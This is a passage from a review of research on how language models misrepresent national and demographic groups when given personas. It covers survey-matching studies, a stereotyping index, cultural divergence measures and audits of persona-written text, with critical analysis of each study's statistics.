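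The personas also had little effect. A model's answers were closer to those of people whose nationality matched its persona, but only by 0.038 on the World Values Survey questions and 0.014 on the moral questionnaire. Switching a model from an American to a Chinese persona would reduce the American lead by twice these amounts, which is roughly a quarter of the lead on the first set of questions and a sixth on the second. The language of the prompt had a similar effect (0.042 and 0.017).

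Most of the remaining difference on the survey questions came from a few topics. Like the Americans, the models found homosexuality and casual sex more justifiable than the Chinese participants did, and corporal punishment less justifiable. On the moral questionnaire, the main difference was over care, which Americans and models rated highest of the six concerns and Chinese participants rated as average. Haslett and colleagues suggest that training models to be harmless may have made their answers more like the Americans'.

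The prompt may partly explain the small effects. Haslett and colleagues told the models only "You are from China" or "You are a Chinese national", without asking for a typical Chinese answer or a prediction of one. Their similarity measure also ignores how widely the ratings are spread. If people rate three actions 4, 5 and 6 and a model rates them 1, 5 and 9, the similarity is a perfect 1. So the study shows that naming a nationality didn't give the models the right pattern of moral judgments, but not whether they exaggerated the differences they did reproduce.

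The Chinese participants' answers varied considerably. On the moral questionnaire, their average ratings were slightly closer to those of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese people. Even if a persona gave a model the average Chinese profile, the model would still differ from many Chinese people.

### Estimates of moral values in 48 countries

*Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, a larger study of the same moral questionnaire published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, found errors that varied by country. The psychologist Aliah Zewail and three co-authors asked OpenAI's models to estimate how the average person in each of 48 countries would respond. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*, reports that the team compared 103,680 model responses with those of 90,802 people, whose answers they weighted to match each country's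 age and sex profile. They ran similar tests on Meta's Llama models and Google's Gemini Pro.

Compared with people's own answers, the models overestimated moral concern in Western countries such as the United States, Canada and Australia and underestimated it in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. The errors were largest for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. The models tended to overestimate concern for care and authority in Western countries, and to underestimate concern for equality and purity in most countries, especially less Western ones.

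The pattern held when the researchers asked the questions in local languages and compared the results with answers from 4,666 new participants in nine countries. It also appeared in a test based on a different theory of morality, using data from 63 countries.

The study uses "stereotyping" for errors that follow a predictable pattern, whether or not they exaggerate differences between countries. The same errors can widen or narrow the gap between two countries, depending on which country's people are actually more concerned. Suppose Nigerians average 4.2 on the five-point scale and Canadians 3.6. A model that rates Nigerians 0.4 too low and Canadians 0.2 too high puts both at 3.8 and erases the difference. If the true averages were reversed, the same errors would double the gap from 0.6 to 1.2.

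The models underestimated concern about purity in non-Western countries. A model relying on the stereotype that these societies are more traditional should overestimate it, as the Anthropic model overestimated Russian disapproval of sex outside marriage. The two results come from different models and questions, and purity covers more than sexual morality. Still, they make it hard to argue that models apply the same conservative stereotype to every non-Western country.

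Some of the error may also come from national differences in how people use rating scales. A model that reproduced people's values but not their tendency to agree strongly with every statement would seem to underestimate all six concerns. Repeating the study in local languages or with another questionnaire would not rule this out. The participants were recruited online, and Dolan notes that they may be better educated and more globally connected than other people in their countries.

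### What a matching average leaves out

A model can match a country's average and still misrepresent how much people there disagree. Suppose half of a country's people answer 1 when asked whether homosexuality is justifiable, and half answer 9. A model that always answers 5 matches the average but gives an answer nobody there chose. Tao and colleagues' map, which uses national averages, would show no error on this question. Zewail and her co-authors asked for the average person's answer, so their estimates don't measure disagreement within a country either.

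Scoring a model against individuals, as AlKhamissi and colleagues did, doesn't solve the problem. If 60% of a country answers yes to a yes/no question, a model that always answers yes matches 60% of people, while one that answers yes 60% of the time, as the population does, matches only 52% (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Giving partial credit for near misses also rewards a model for always giving the same answer. If people are spread evenly over a five-point scale, always choosing the middle option earns 0.70 on average, while drawing answers from the true distribution earns 0.60.

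The way researchers collect answers can also remove variety. AlKhamissi and colleagues sampled each answer five times and kept the most common one. If a model answers yes 60% of the time, the majority of five samples is yes 68% of the time. Some of the uniformity in such results therefore comes from the procedure rather than the model.

Durmus and colleagues avoided these problems by comparing the probability the model gave each answer with the share of people who chose it. They found that the model's answers varied little, even when the prompt named no country. Asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose it.

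However, their similarity score alone can't show whether a model favours the wrong answer or is too sure of the right one.

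## Measuring exaggeration between groups and lost variety within them

Simulated members of a group usually agree with each other more than real members do, and simulated groups often look further apart than real ones. The second effect is hard to measure because the usual measures of difference between groups rise when answers vary too little within each group, even if every group's average is correct.

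### The dispute over simulated Americans

Researchers first debated this using data from American respondents. In 2023 one group tested GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, on the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of voters. They turned each respondent's traits, including party and ideology, into a short first-person description and had the model continue it. For the 2016 election, GPT-3 gave a vote for Donald Trump an average probability of 43.2%, while 47.7% of the respondents had voted for him. In another test, the model read eleven of a person's survey answers and predicted a twelfth. The associations between answers, measured by Cramér's V, differed from the human figures by an average of only 0.026. Chen and colleagues credit this work with introducing the idea of the silicon sample.

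A 2024 test on the same survey was less favourable. Researchers prompted ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) with the traits of 7,530 respondents and had it rate groups such as Democrats, Muslims and immigrants from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Its overall averages were close to people's, but its ratings varied much less, especially for racial and religious groups. Real partisans rated their own side about 55 points above the other, with a standard deviation of 31, while ChatGPT's simulated partisans showed a gap of about 60 points with a standard deviation of 16. Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024), in *Supporting Information for Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, call this pattern exaggerated extremism.

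The two results are compatible. The 2023 study tested whether traits and answers were correctly associated, and a model can get those associations right even if its answers vary too little. The models also differed. GPT-3 had only been pre-trained, while ChatGPT had also been trained on human feedback, which tends to concentrate a model's probability on fewer answers.

### How strongly a trait predicts the answer

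Chen and colleagues tested four newer models: Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from Anthropic, and Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B from Meta. They gave the models profiles of real survey respondents. The American profiles came from the General Social Survey and listed age, sex, race, education, region, political views and party. The others came from 63 countries in the World Values Survey and listed country, age group, sex, education and whether the person lived in a town or the countryside. The models answered for about 100 respondents per question. The human figures came from the full data, which covered 14,704 Americans and 91,774 people in the 63 countries.

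Chen and colleagues used one prompt to have the model predict the single answer that "this specific person" would give, and another to have it give the probability of each answer. They then calculated the stereotyping index for each question and trait. An index of 0.10 means that the trait explains ten percentage points more of the variation in the model's answers than in people's. The table gives the median over all pairs of question and trait.

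| Model | US survey, single answer | US survey, distribution | World Values Survey, single answer | World Values Survey, distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.048 | 0.059 | 0.087 | 0.056 (40% of outputs invalid) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.081 | 0.104 | 0.107 | 0.103 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.026 | 0.026 (57% invalid) | 0.030 | unusable (85% invalid) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.051 | 0.031 | 0.136 | 0.054 |

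Every median is positive, and in each family the more capable model has the higher index wherever both models gave usable output. Some individual results are far larger than the medians. Political views explain about 10% of the variation in attitudes to gender roles among real Americans, but 60% to 69% in the models. For confidence in banks, they explain about 1.5% of the variation among people and up to 67% in a model. The share of real Americans with a great deal of confidence in banks ranges only from 13% to 24% across seven political categories, from extremely liberal to extremely conservative.

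Only three of the ten American questions (happiness, gender roles and banks) have ordered answers, so the American medians are based on those three. Chen and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with Cramér's V, which works for all ten. With the single-answer prompt, Sonnet's median was 0.152 above the human figure on the American survey and 0.160 above it on the World Values Survey, so the exaggeration doesn't depend on how the researchers numbered the answers.

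They also estimated how large a difference between groups a market researcher would infer from the simulation. For each question and trait, they calculated the share of each group that answered at the high end of the scale, then took the gap between the highest and lowest shares. Sonnet's median gap was 2.3 times the human gap on the American survey and 2.5 times on the World Values Survey. Across all four models, the medians ranged from 1.3 to 4.7 times the human gap.

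One World Values Survey question asks whether the government should take more responsibility for providing for everyone or whether people should provide for themselves. Human respondents' answers differ by under 5 points between education levels, while Sonnet's differ by 74 points.

Sonnet also ranked the wrong group first in 50% of the American cases and 72% of the international ones. These rates overstate how far off it was, because a tiny error is enough to change which group ranks first when the groups hardly differ.

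### A good guess can look like a stereotype

Always naming a group's most common answer is the best way to predict individuals, but it can look like stereotyping. Suppose again that country A splits 60/40 on a yes/no question and country B splits 40/60. A forecaster who knows these shares exactly will predict yes for everyone in A and no for everyone in B. Country then explains 100% of the variation in the forecasts but 4% of the variation in people's actual answers, and the stereotyping index is 0.96 even though the forecaster has no false belief about either country.

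Best guesses can also hide a difference between countries. If 60% of people in country A would answer yes and 80% in country B would, the forecaster predicts yes for everyone in both.

The models do seem to have given best guesses. Chen and colleagues ran each prompt twice at a temperature of 1.0, which leaves the model's own probabilities unchanged. On the American survey, Sonnet changed 1.1% of its answers between runs and Haiku changed 2.6%. A model that drew its answers from a 60/40 split would change 48%.

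But best guessing doesn't explain the result on banks. Real opinion is so similar across the seven political categories that the most common answer is probably the same in all of them. A forecaster who knew this would predict that answer for everyone, so the predictions wouldn't vary with politics. Politics explains up to 67% of the variation in the model's answers, so the model must be wrongly predicting different typical answers for different political groups.

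The models also often guessed wrong. Chen and colleagues compared them with a demographic lookup, a table of the most common answers among real people with given traits. They built the table from half of the respondents and tested it on the other half. For the World Values Survey, the table grouped people by country, education and age group, or by country alone where fewer than 20 people shared all three.

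On the American survey, the lookup predicted 58.9% of individual answers correctly. The best models tied with it, and Llama-3.1-8B did about nine percentage points worse. Logistic regression on the same traits reached 62.2%. On the World Values Survey, the lookup was right 38.8% of the time, while the four models were right only 17.0% to 24.9% with the single-answer prompt. Many of the models' wrong answers were close, though. On average, the best model missed by 1.83 points on the answer scales and the lookup by 1.74.

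The models' best guesses about other countries were often not the most common answers there. The index combines this error with the loss of variety that comes with any best guess. The lookup's variance share could help separate the two. Because the lookup bases its best guesses on the right numbers, its share would show how much exaggeration to expect from best guesses alone. Chen and colleagues report the lookup's accuracy but not its variance share.

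The distribution prompt, which asks for probabilities, is a fairer test. The forecaster in the example would answer it with 60/40 for each person in A and 40/60 for each person in B, which gives the right amount of disagreement. If guessing were the main cause of the exaggeration, the index should fall sharply with this prompt. On the World Values Survey, it fell by more than half for Llama-3.3-70B but barely changed for Sonnet. On the American survey, it rose for both Claude models.

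The strength of this evidence depends on how Chen and colleagues calculated a variance share from probabilities. Treating each reported distribution as a set of people gives the correct 4% in the example. Replacing each distribution with its average or its most likely answer again removes the disagreement within each group and gives 100%. They write that the index captures the full spread within each group, which suggests they used the full distributions, but neither the text nor the appendices give the calculation. If they did, the results for Sonnet are good evidence that more than best guessing is involved.

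### What a sample of a hundred people can show

The models answered for about 100 people per question, and a variance share from so small a sample comes out too high. Groups in a small sample differ by chance even when the populations behind them are identical. If $k$ groups have no real differences, the expected variance share among $n$ respondents is

$$\mathbb{E}[\eta^2] = \frac{k-1}{n-1}.$$

The expected share is almost zero in the full surveys. For 99 Americans in seven political categories, it is 6/98, or 6%. The World Values Survey sample had about 91 respondents per question. If they came from all 63 countries, the expected share for country is 62/90, or 69%, and with only 20 countries it is still 21%. A model that simulated every respondent perfectly would therefore appear to exaggerate national differences.

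Chen and colleagues don't mention correcting for this bias. Their confidence intervals come from resampling the same respondents, which doesn't remove it. Cramér's V has a similar bias in small samples. Calculating the human share from the same 100 people instead of the full survey would fix the problem.

Chance does not explain the findings about American politics. A perfect simulation of 99 people would put the share for confidence in banks at about 7%, far below 67%, and the share for gender roles at about 16%, far below the models' 60% to 69%. The medians in the table are less certain, because chance alone could produce several of them. The results for country are the weakest. The paper refers to 32 combinations of question and country, but there were only 16 questions, so the count must also include another trait.

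Chance also widens the gap between the highest and lowest groups. If everyone in seven groups of 14 people has a 20% chance of giving a certain answer, the highest group will on average be nearly 30 points above the lowest. Chance could therefore explain part of the two- to fourfold inflation. It could not explain the 74-point difference between education levels, because it would produce a gap of about 15 to 20 points among three or four groups of the size involved.

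### Divergence between countries

Chae and colleagues used more simulated respondents in fewer countries, so chance affects their results much less. They created 300 respondents per country with each of three methods and four open-weight models: Gemma-3-4B, Qwen3.5-9B, Qwen3.5-27B and Llama-2-13B. The respondents answered six World Values Survey questions, on respect for authority, happiness, trust, abortion, signing petitions and national pride. The countries were Argentina, Australia, Germany, India, Kenya and the United States. Simulated Argentines, Australians and Indians also took a 50-item personality test.

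The paper's measure starts from the average of all the countries' response distributions, with each country counting equally. With $m$ questions and $n$ countries, cultural divergence is the average Jensen-Shannon divergence between $P_{cq}$, country $c$'s distribution on question $q$, and $A_q$, the overall average for that question:

$$\text{CD} = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{q=1}^{m}\sum_{c=1}^{n} D_{JS}(P_{cq}, A_q).$$

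Chae and colleagues report the model's cultural divergence as a percentage of the divergence measured in humans. At 100%, the simulated countries differ from each other as much as the real ones do.

The simplest method was to tell the model that it was an average human being born and living in the country. This produced between 184% and 501% of the human divergence across the two questionnaires. A second method, which produced 44% to 99%, took one-line personas from the PersonaHub collection, assigned them to a country and used a model to expand them into characters. The third followed the DeepPersona system and filled in a long profile with an occupation, a religion, political leanings, personality traits and hobbies. It produced 14% to 59%. Generating the answers again with different random seeds changed the results little.

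These percentages overstate the differences because the divergence grows roughly with the square of the gap. When Chae and colleagues moved every country's real distribution 1.5 times as far from the overall average, the divergence rose to 254% on the survey questions and 231% on the personality test. If nothing else had changed, figures of 184% to 501% would mean that the models stretched national differences by a factor of about 1.3 to 2.2. Figures of 14% to 59% would mean that they kept just under 40% to nearly 80% of the real differences.

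The divergences among real people are also small, at 0.022 on the six survey questions and 0.005 on the personality test. The highest percentage, 501%, comes from the personality test, and in absolute terms it is only slightly more than the divergence among real people on the survey questions.

The usual practice of choosing the method whose answers are closest to people's real ones would favour a method that removes national differences. A simulator that gave all six countries the same answers, equal to their overall average, would score 0% on preserving differences. Yet its average Jensen-Shannon divergence from each country's real answers would be 0.022, lower than the 0.085 achieved by the best combination of model and method on those questions. The DeepPersona method had the lowest divergence in six of eight comparisons but preserved the least national difference in all eight.

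### How lost variety raises the divergence

A model can have a high cultural divergence even when it matches each country's average answer. For example, on a question with a five-point scale, a model might match the average answers of people in countries A and B but use only the middle of the scale.

| Share choosing each answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in A | 30% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 2.6 |
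| People in B | 10% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 30% | 3.4 |
| Model for A | 0% | 40% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 2.6 |
| Model for B | 0% | 0% | 60% | 40% | 0% | 3.4 |

The cultural divergence is 0.020 for the people and 0.125 for the model, so the model scores 638%, higher than anything Chae and colleagues measured. The variance share also rises, from 8% for the people to 40% for the model. Both measures rise even though the gap between the averages is 0.8 points for the people and the model alike, because the real distributions overlap heavily while the model's have only one answer in common.

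The country-only prompt probably causes this kind of narrowing. All 300 simulated Kenyans received the same instruction, so their answers could vary only through random sampling, and the instruction asked for an average person. The figures of 184% to 501% show that the simulated countries overlapped too little, but not whether the models moved the countries' averages apart or gave nearly the same answer 300 times. Reporting the gaps between averages and the spread within each country alongside the percentage would distinguish these two explanations.

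Cultural divergence also doesn't measure direction, as Chae and colleagues acknowledge. If a model swapped the answers of Germans and Kenyans, the score would stay at 100%. The overall percentage doesn't apply to every country either. With the country-only prompt, Llama-2-13B scored 184% on the six survey questions, but it made India less than half as distinctive as it really is.

### Profiles that do not fit the country

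The DeepPersona method scored low for a reason that has little to do with what the models know. Chae and colleagues drew the profiles' traits from the same lists for every country, without adjusting for how common each trait is there. Simulated Germans and Kenyans were therefore equally likely to be religious, although the real populations differ greatly. If a model bases its answers on the religion and politics in a profile, its answers for the two countries will be similar even if it answers perfectly for each person described.

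The paper names this as a possible cause of the low scores. The PersonaHub characters began as one-line descriptions that Chae and colleagues each assigned to a country, so they may have the same problem. A fair test of long profiles would draw the traits from each country's census or survey data. The result shows that detailed profiles can remove national differences when they don't match the country, but it doesn't show that detail itself removes them.

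### Random choice and the order of the options

The way researchers get answers from a model can affect the result as much as the model's opinions do. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) put 143 World Values Survey questions to four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, without a persona. He compared greedy decoding (temperature 0) with random sampling at a temperature of 0.7, and asking for only a number with asking the model to reason before answering.

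Greedy decoding made the models' answers less like people's than sampling did. Libovický converted all the scales to a range from 0 to 1 and averaged the squared difference between the model's answers and people's average answers. Sampling brought the models closer to Americans on this measure in all eight combinations of model and prompt. It also reduced the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares whole distributions, in seven of the eight.

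The change was largest for Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model when it reasoned before answering. With greedy decoding, its squared difference from Americans was 0.188, much larger than the 0.069 between Germans and Iranians. With sampling, the difference fell to 0.022, which is about as close as people in Western countries are to each other. Americans and Britons, for example, differ by 0.009.

Libovický found that averages become stable at about 100 samples and Kullback-Leibler divergence at several hundred. Many earlier studies drew ten or fewer. By Libovický's standard, the 300 answers per country in Chae and colleagues' study are enough for averages and about the minimum for comparing distributions.

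Sampling doesn't guarantee variety. Chen and colleagues sampled at a higher temperature than Libovický and still got nearly the same answers each time. Reversing the order of the answer options had a much larger effect than sampling again, changing about 10% of the Claude models' answers on the American survey and between 14% and 23% on the World Values Survey. In a study that always lists the options in the same order, part of what looks like a group's opinion may be an effect of that order.

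Libovický also measured a loss of variety in how each respondent's answers relate to one another, which question-by-question comparisons miss. He treated each run of a model as one respondent, calculated the correlations between every pair of questions, and compared the resulting patterns.

Pairs of countries differed by between 0.64 and 0.95 on his measure of distance between these patterns. The models differed from people by between 1.1 and 2.1, and in most set-ups their answers were more strongly correlated with one another than people's were. Mistral's model, whose average answers were closest to Americans', was still 1.62 away from them. A reader who knew one of its answers could predict the others far better than they could for a real American.

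### When the same answers exaggerate and flatten

Two studies of the same model can disagree because they used different prompts. On the six survey questions, Qwen3.5-27B produced 439% of the human divergence with the country-only prompt, 61% with the PersonaHub characters and 27% with the DeepPersona profiles. Saying that this model exaggerates or flattens differences therefore makes sense only if the prompt is specified.

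Different measures can also lead to opposite conclusions about the same answers. Suppose people in two countries average 3 and 5 on a ten-point scale, with a standard deviation of 2 in each country. Country then explains 20% of the variance. A model answers 3 for everyone in the first country and 4 for everyone in the second. This halves the gap between the averages, so judged by averages, the model flattens national differences. But the model's answers don't vary within a country, so country explains 100% of their variance, and by that measure the model exaggerates national differences.

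A model can also exaggerate one trait and understate others as a result. If political views explain 67% of the variation in its answers, traits unrelated to politics can together explain at most 33%. A profile that gives both a person's politics and nationality could therefore produce political groups that are too far apart and national groups that are too similar.

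## Audits of stories, self-descriptions and posts written under a persona

In open-ended text, models often write about a persona's identity even when it is irrelevant to the topic. In *CoMPosT*, Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023) had GPT-4 write online comments about how to read guitar music. Comments written as a "man" praised the clear explanations in a beginner's guide. One written as a "nonbinary person" described learning to read the music as an empowering journey that "transcends the limits of gender".

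Because a survey fixes both the subject and the possible answers, researchers need free text to see what a model brings up unprompted, which compliments it gives and even which language it writes in. Free text also shows the reasons given for an opinion. A simulated respondent may choose the same answer as real ones for a reason that none of them would give. But free text doesn't produce percentages for each answer that can be compared with people's, so researchers need another standard to judge it by.

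### Measuring a persona against the model's defaults

Cheng and colleagues use "caricature" in a different sense from the one used so far. They call a text a caricature if it exaggerates the features that set the persona apart instead of responding to the topic. This definition doesn't refer to how real members of the group write, so measuring caricature requires only the model's output.

GPT-4 wrote 100 comments for each combination of persona and topic. The 15 personas were five racial or ethnic groups, three genders, three political leanings, three ages and a plain "person". Each of the 30 topic pairs had a general topic and a more specific version of it, such as abortion and whether abortion should be legal. In a separate test, the same personas answered 30 contentious survey questions in an interview, without a list of answers to choose from.

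The method compares these texts with two kinds of default. GPT-4 writes the default-persona comments about guitar music as a "person", which shows what it says about the topic when the prompt names no group. It also writes default-topic comments as a nonbinary person, about nothing in particular, to show what it associates with the persona alone.

The individuation score measures whether the persona makes a detectable difference. Software converts each comment into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A classifier learns from 80% of the comments to distinguish the nonbinary person's comments on guitar music from those of the plain "person". The score is the classifier's accuracy on the other 20%, and 0.5 is chance level.

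A persona can reasonably affect what someone writes, so a high individuation score doesn't establish caricature. The exaggeration score adds a direction. Cheng and colleagues found the words that best separate the two kinds of default comments. For a nonbinary person writing about how to dress for a funeral, these included "gender" and "identity" on the persona's side and "funeral" and "dress" on the topic's. They then subtracted the average embedding of the topic words from that of the persona words, which gives an axis $V$ running from topic to persona. The score is

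$$E = \frac{\cos(S_{p,t},V) - \cos(S_t,V)}{\cos(S_p,V) - \cos(S_t,V)}.$$

Here $S_{p,t}$ is the set of the persona's comments on the topic, $S_t$ the default-persona comments, $S_p$ the default-topic comments, and $\cos$ the average cosine similarity of a set's comments to the axis. A score of 0 means that the persona's comments are as topical as the default persona's, and a score of 1 means that they are as much about identity as if the prompt had named no topic. If the average similarities were 0.4 for $S_{p,t}$, −0.2 for $S_t$ and 0.6 for $S_p$, the score would be 0.6/0.8 = 0.75.

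The classifier could distinguish every persona from the default. In the interviews, its average accuracy was above 0.95 for each one, partly because those answers varied less, which made them easier to separate. Reduced variety also raised the divergence between simulated countries.

Exaggeration in the forum comments was highest for the nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas. In the interviews, an 80-year-old persona replaced the Black one in the top five. The male and female personas had the lowest scores. General, uncontroversial topics produced the most exaggeration, led by health, philosophy and religion, education and communications, relationships, and finance and business. Scores fell as Cheng and colleagues narrowed the topic of health in five steps. When the topic is vague, the model seems more likely to write about the persona instead.

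A low score doesn't mean that a persona is free of stereotypes, because the default output that the method uses as its standard can contain them. When given no topic, GPT-4's "woman" often reviewed a vacuum cleaner, while its "man" reviewed a smartphone or a laptop. The words "vacuum" and "suction" therefore helped to define the woman's end of the axis, and her comments on other topics scored low because they didn't mention vacuum cleaners.

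The ranking of personas comes from GPT-4, an old model, and reflects its behavior in 2023. *Shachi* (Kuroki, Tian and colleagues, 2025) has since rebuilt the test as one of ten benchmark tasks for simulated agents.

### Words that set a group apart

*Marked Personas* (Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky, 2023) compared groups with each other instead of with a topic. Linguists call a category marked if speakers name it explicitly and unmarked if they take it for granted. American writers, for example, often mention that someone is Black but rarely that someone is White. The study treated White people and men as the unmarked groups.

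GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote 2,700 self-descriptions in response to prompts such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." The prompts covered 15 groups, each combining one of five races or ethnicities with one of three genders. A word counts as marked for a group if it is significantly more common in that group's texts than in the unmarked group's, adjusting for the word's overall frequency. For Asian women, a word must meet this standard against both the texts about White people and the texts about men.

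The marked words for Asian women included "petite", "delicate" and "almond-shaped". Those for Black women included "strength" and "resilience", and those for Middle Eastern people included "religious" and "headscarf". Almost all the words were neutral or complimentary, so a filter for insults would have missed them. The models also wrote short stories, in which martial arts set Asian characters apart. The only distinctive words for the unmarked groups, apart from explicit labels, were neutral ones such as "town" and "shop".

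Cheng and colleagues also compared the models' texts with self-descriptions that Black and White Americans had written in response to the same prompts in earlier research. They counted how many words in each text appeared on published lists of Black and White stereotypes, and found higher rates in the models' texts. However, the human texts contained a wider range of listed words, while the models used only those that sounded positive or neutral. GPT-3.5 used more words from the Black list for White people than for Black people, because it described White men as tall and athletic. Counting words from a fixed list can therefore find a stereotype where there is none and miss stereotypes that aren't on the list, such as resilience.

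The marked-words method finds distinctive words without a predefined list, but it doesn't show whether those words are stereotypes. Suppose 20 of 100 real people from one ethnic group mention their heritage when describing themselves, compared with 2 of 100 from another group. "Heritage" would be a marked word in the first group's own writing. If a model mentions heritage in 95 of 100 texts for that group, the word is marked there too, and only a comparison with the human rate of 20% shows the exaggeration. Cheng and colleagues relied on research about the history of each image to decide which words were harmful. That research can explain why a word might offend, but it doesn't measure how often real people use it.

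### Comparing the model with insiders and outsiders

*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025) compares models with human participants, which the other methods mostly do not do. The study covered 3,200 participants in the United States, 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability, and four models from 2023: GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Llama-2-Chat 7B and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored 7B.

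People with each identity answered for themselves, and people without it answered as they imagined someone with it would. The researchers then measured whether the model's answers were closer to the first group's or the second's. A model that mentioned faith as often as people with the identity did would not be penalized for it, so this design guards against mistaking an accurate detail for a stereotype.

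Wang and colleagues call it misportrayal when a model's answers resemble outsiders' imitations of a group more than group members' own accounts. They compared each persona on six measures of similarity in each of four models. When asked what life is like for the group in American society, the models were significantly closer to the outsiders in 23 of 24 comparisons for a White person, 18 for a person with impaired vision and 16 for a nonbinary person. On political questions, misportrayal was most common for nonbinary people (32 of 48 comparisons), people with impaired vision and Generation Z (27 each), and women (26). The models showed no such effect when they judged whether a message was toxic or rewrote something more positively.

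Given the persona of a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 wrote that it thought about immigration differently because it couldn't fully see images of crowds at the border. A multiple-choice question would have recorded the opinion but not the odd reason for it.

Wang and colleagues attribute misportrayal to the training data. Text rarely states its author's identity, and when text mentions an identity, its author may well be an outsider. For example, White people seldom refer to their own race, so the phrase "a White person" may lead a model to draw on text written by others. This explanation fits the results, but the study didn't examine the training data. For many of the identities, insiders' and outsiders' answers also differed little, so a model's answers can be closer to the outsiders' and still be close to the insiders'.

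The other harm they name is flattening, or homogenization. On nearly all of their four measures of diversity, every model's answers varied less than people's did. The researchers also had each answer sorted into one of five categories, and a hundred answers from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 tended to cover only three. That figure is less reliable because people categorized their own answers while GPT-3.5 categorized the models'. Comparisons of embeddings also showed less variety, however. The models often described being nonbinary as a uniform struggle to have one's pronouns respected, while one participant wrote of using both "he" and "they".

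Raising GPT-4's temperature from 1.0 to 1.4 made the model write nonsense, and its answers were still less varied than people's on three of the four measures.

Wang and colleagues blame the usual training objective, cross-entropy, for favouring the most likely answer. This part of their argument is weak, because cross-entropy favours matching the real split of answers. If 60% of people say yes, a model that gives yes a probability of 60% has an average loss of 0.67, while one that gives it 90% has a loss of 0.98. Later training on chosen or preferred answers is a more likely cause, at least where the training text contains the full range of opinion.

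### Newer models and different prompts

*The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (Lutz, Sen and colleagues, 2025) found the same kinds of words in newer models. The study had five open-weight models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families write self-descriptions and social media bios for 15 combinations of race or ethnicity and gender. Words about resilience still distinguished Black personas, while the distinguishing words were about heritage for the non-White groups, faith for Middle Eastern personas and gender identity for nonbinary ones.

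Lutz and colleagues counted marked words and measured semantic diversity, the average distance between the embeddings of texts written for the same persona. They removed labels repeated from the prompt so that "as a Hispanic woman" wouldn't count as distinctive.

Nonbinary, Hispanic and Middle Eastern personas did worst overall, but not on every measure or in every model. Texts for Hispanic personas were less varied than those for White personas in all five models and had significantly more marked words in four. Texts for Middle Eastern personas were less varied in four models and had more marked words in three. Texts for nonbinary personas were less varied than those for male personas in four models, but had significantly more marked words only in OLMo-2-7B. Diversity scores fell moderately, by roughly 0.01 to 0.05 from starting values of 0.30 to 0.51.

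The models also sometimes switched languages for Hispanic personas, even though all the prompts were in English and placed the persona in the United States. Across the five models, up to 10.5% of the texts for Hispanic personas weren't in English, compared with at most 0.8% for any other racial or ethnic group. When the prompt told OLMo-2-32B to think of a Hispanic person and describe them, almost 99% of its self-descriptions were in another language. Survey questions with fixed answers would not reveal this language switching.

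The wording of the persona prompt strongly affected the results. The prompts gave an identity in one of three ways: as a label ("a Hispanic woman"), as a form-like entry ("a person of race/ethnicity 'Hispanic' and gender 'female'"), or through a title and surname ("Ms. Garcia"). They assigned the role by direct instruction, by asking about a third person, or through a short interview in which the persona had already answered questions about itself. The table shows the change in results when a name replaced a label and when an interview replaced a direct instruction, averaged over all groups and both writing tasks.

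| Model | Marked words, name | Marked words, interview | Diversity, name | Diversity, interview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | −14.2 | −11.6 | +0.068 | no clear change |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −6.2 | −6.1 | +0.021 | +0.041 |
| OLMo-2-32B | −5.6 | −3.7 | +0.034 | +0.030 |
| OLMo-2-7B | −4.5 | −3.5 | +0.036 | +0.018 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −18.9 | −15.3 | +0.068 | no clear change |

Part of Gemma's improvement with interviews may come from missing data. For some personas, Gemma refused or described itself as an AI in up to 100% of its interview texts. Lutz and colleagues excluded these texts, which left less data and so made it harder for words to reach statistical significance. Llama-3.3-70B and the two OLMo models almost never broke character, so their results don't have this problem.

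Results from names are harder to interpret. The prompts used ten surnames for each racial or ethnic group, which could have added variety, but the results were similar when Lutz and colleagues measured diversity for each name separately. A more serious concern is that a name may be a weaker cue. One model made "Mr. Jeanbaptiste", a surname chosen to signal a Black American, a history enthusiast from Paris. If a model doesn't connect a name with the intended group, the marked words disappear because the model isn't describing that group.

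When Wang and colleagues replaced "a Black man" or "a Black woman" with full names such as Darnell Pierre, the models' answers often moved closer to Black participants' own answers. Exceptions included Llama-2's answers for Black men, and names helped less for White personas.

Lutz and colleagues had no human self-descriptions to compare with the models' texts. They start from the view that self-descriptions shouldn't differ by race or gender alone, and cite research suggesting that people's real self-descriptions differ little by such traits. They also acknowledge that not every marked word is a stereotype. Measuring diversity is useful because a hundred nearly identical texts represent any group poorly, even if each is plausible. But without human texts, we can't tell how much variety to expect.

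These audits mostly concern ethnic groups within the United States, so their findings on Hispanic and Middle Eastern personas are only indirect evidence about a persona from Mexico or Egypt. Experiments with explicit and implicit country cues in stories help fill this gap.

### Personas with a view unusual for their group

If the prompt states the persona's opinion, researchers can identify a stereotyped answer without comparing it to human writing. Liu, Diab and Fried (2024) used this approach in *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* to test "incongruous personas", in which one trait makes another less likely, such as a political liberal who supports higher military spending. They calculated from Pew data that 44.5% of Americans who call themselves liberal or conservative hold at least one of the ten beliefs most closely tied to the other side.

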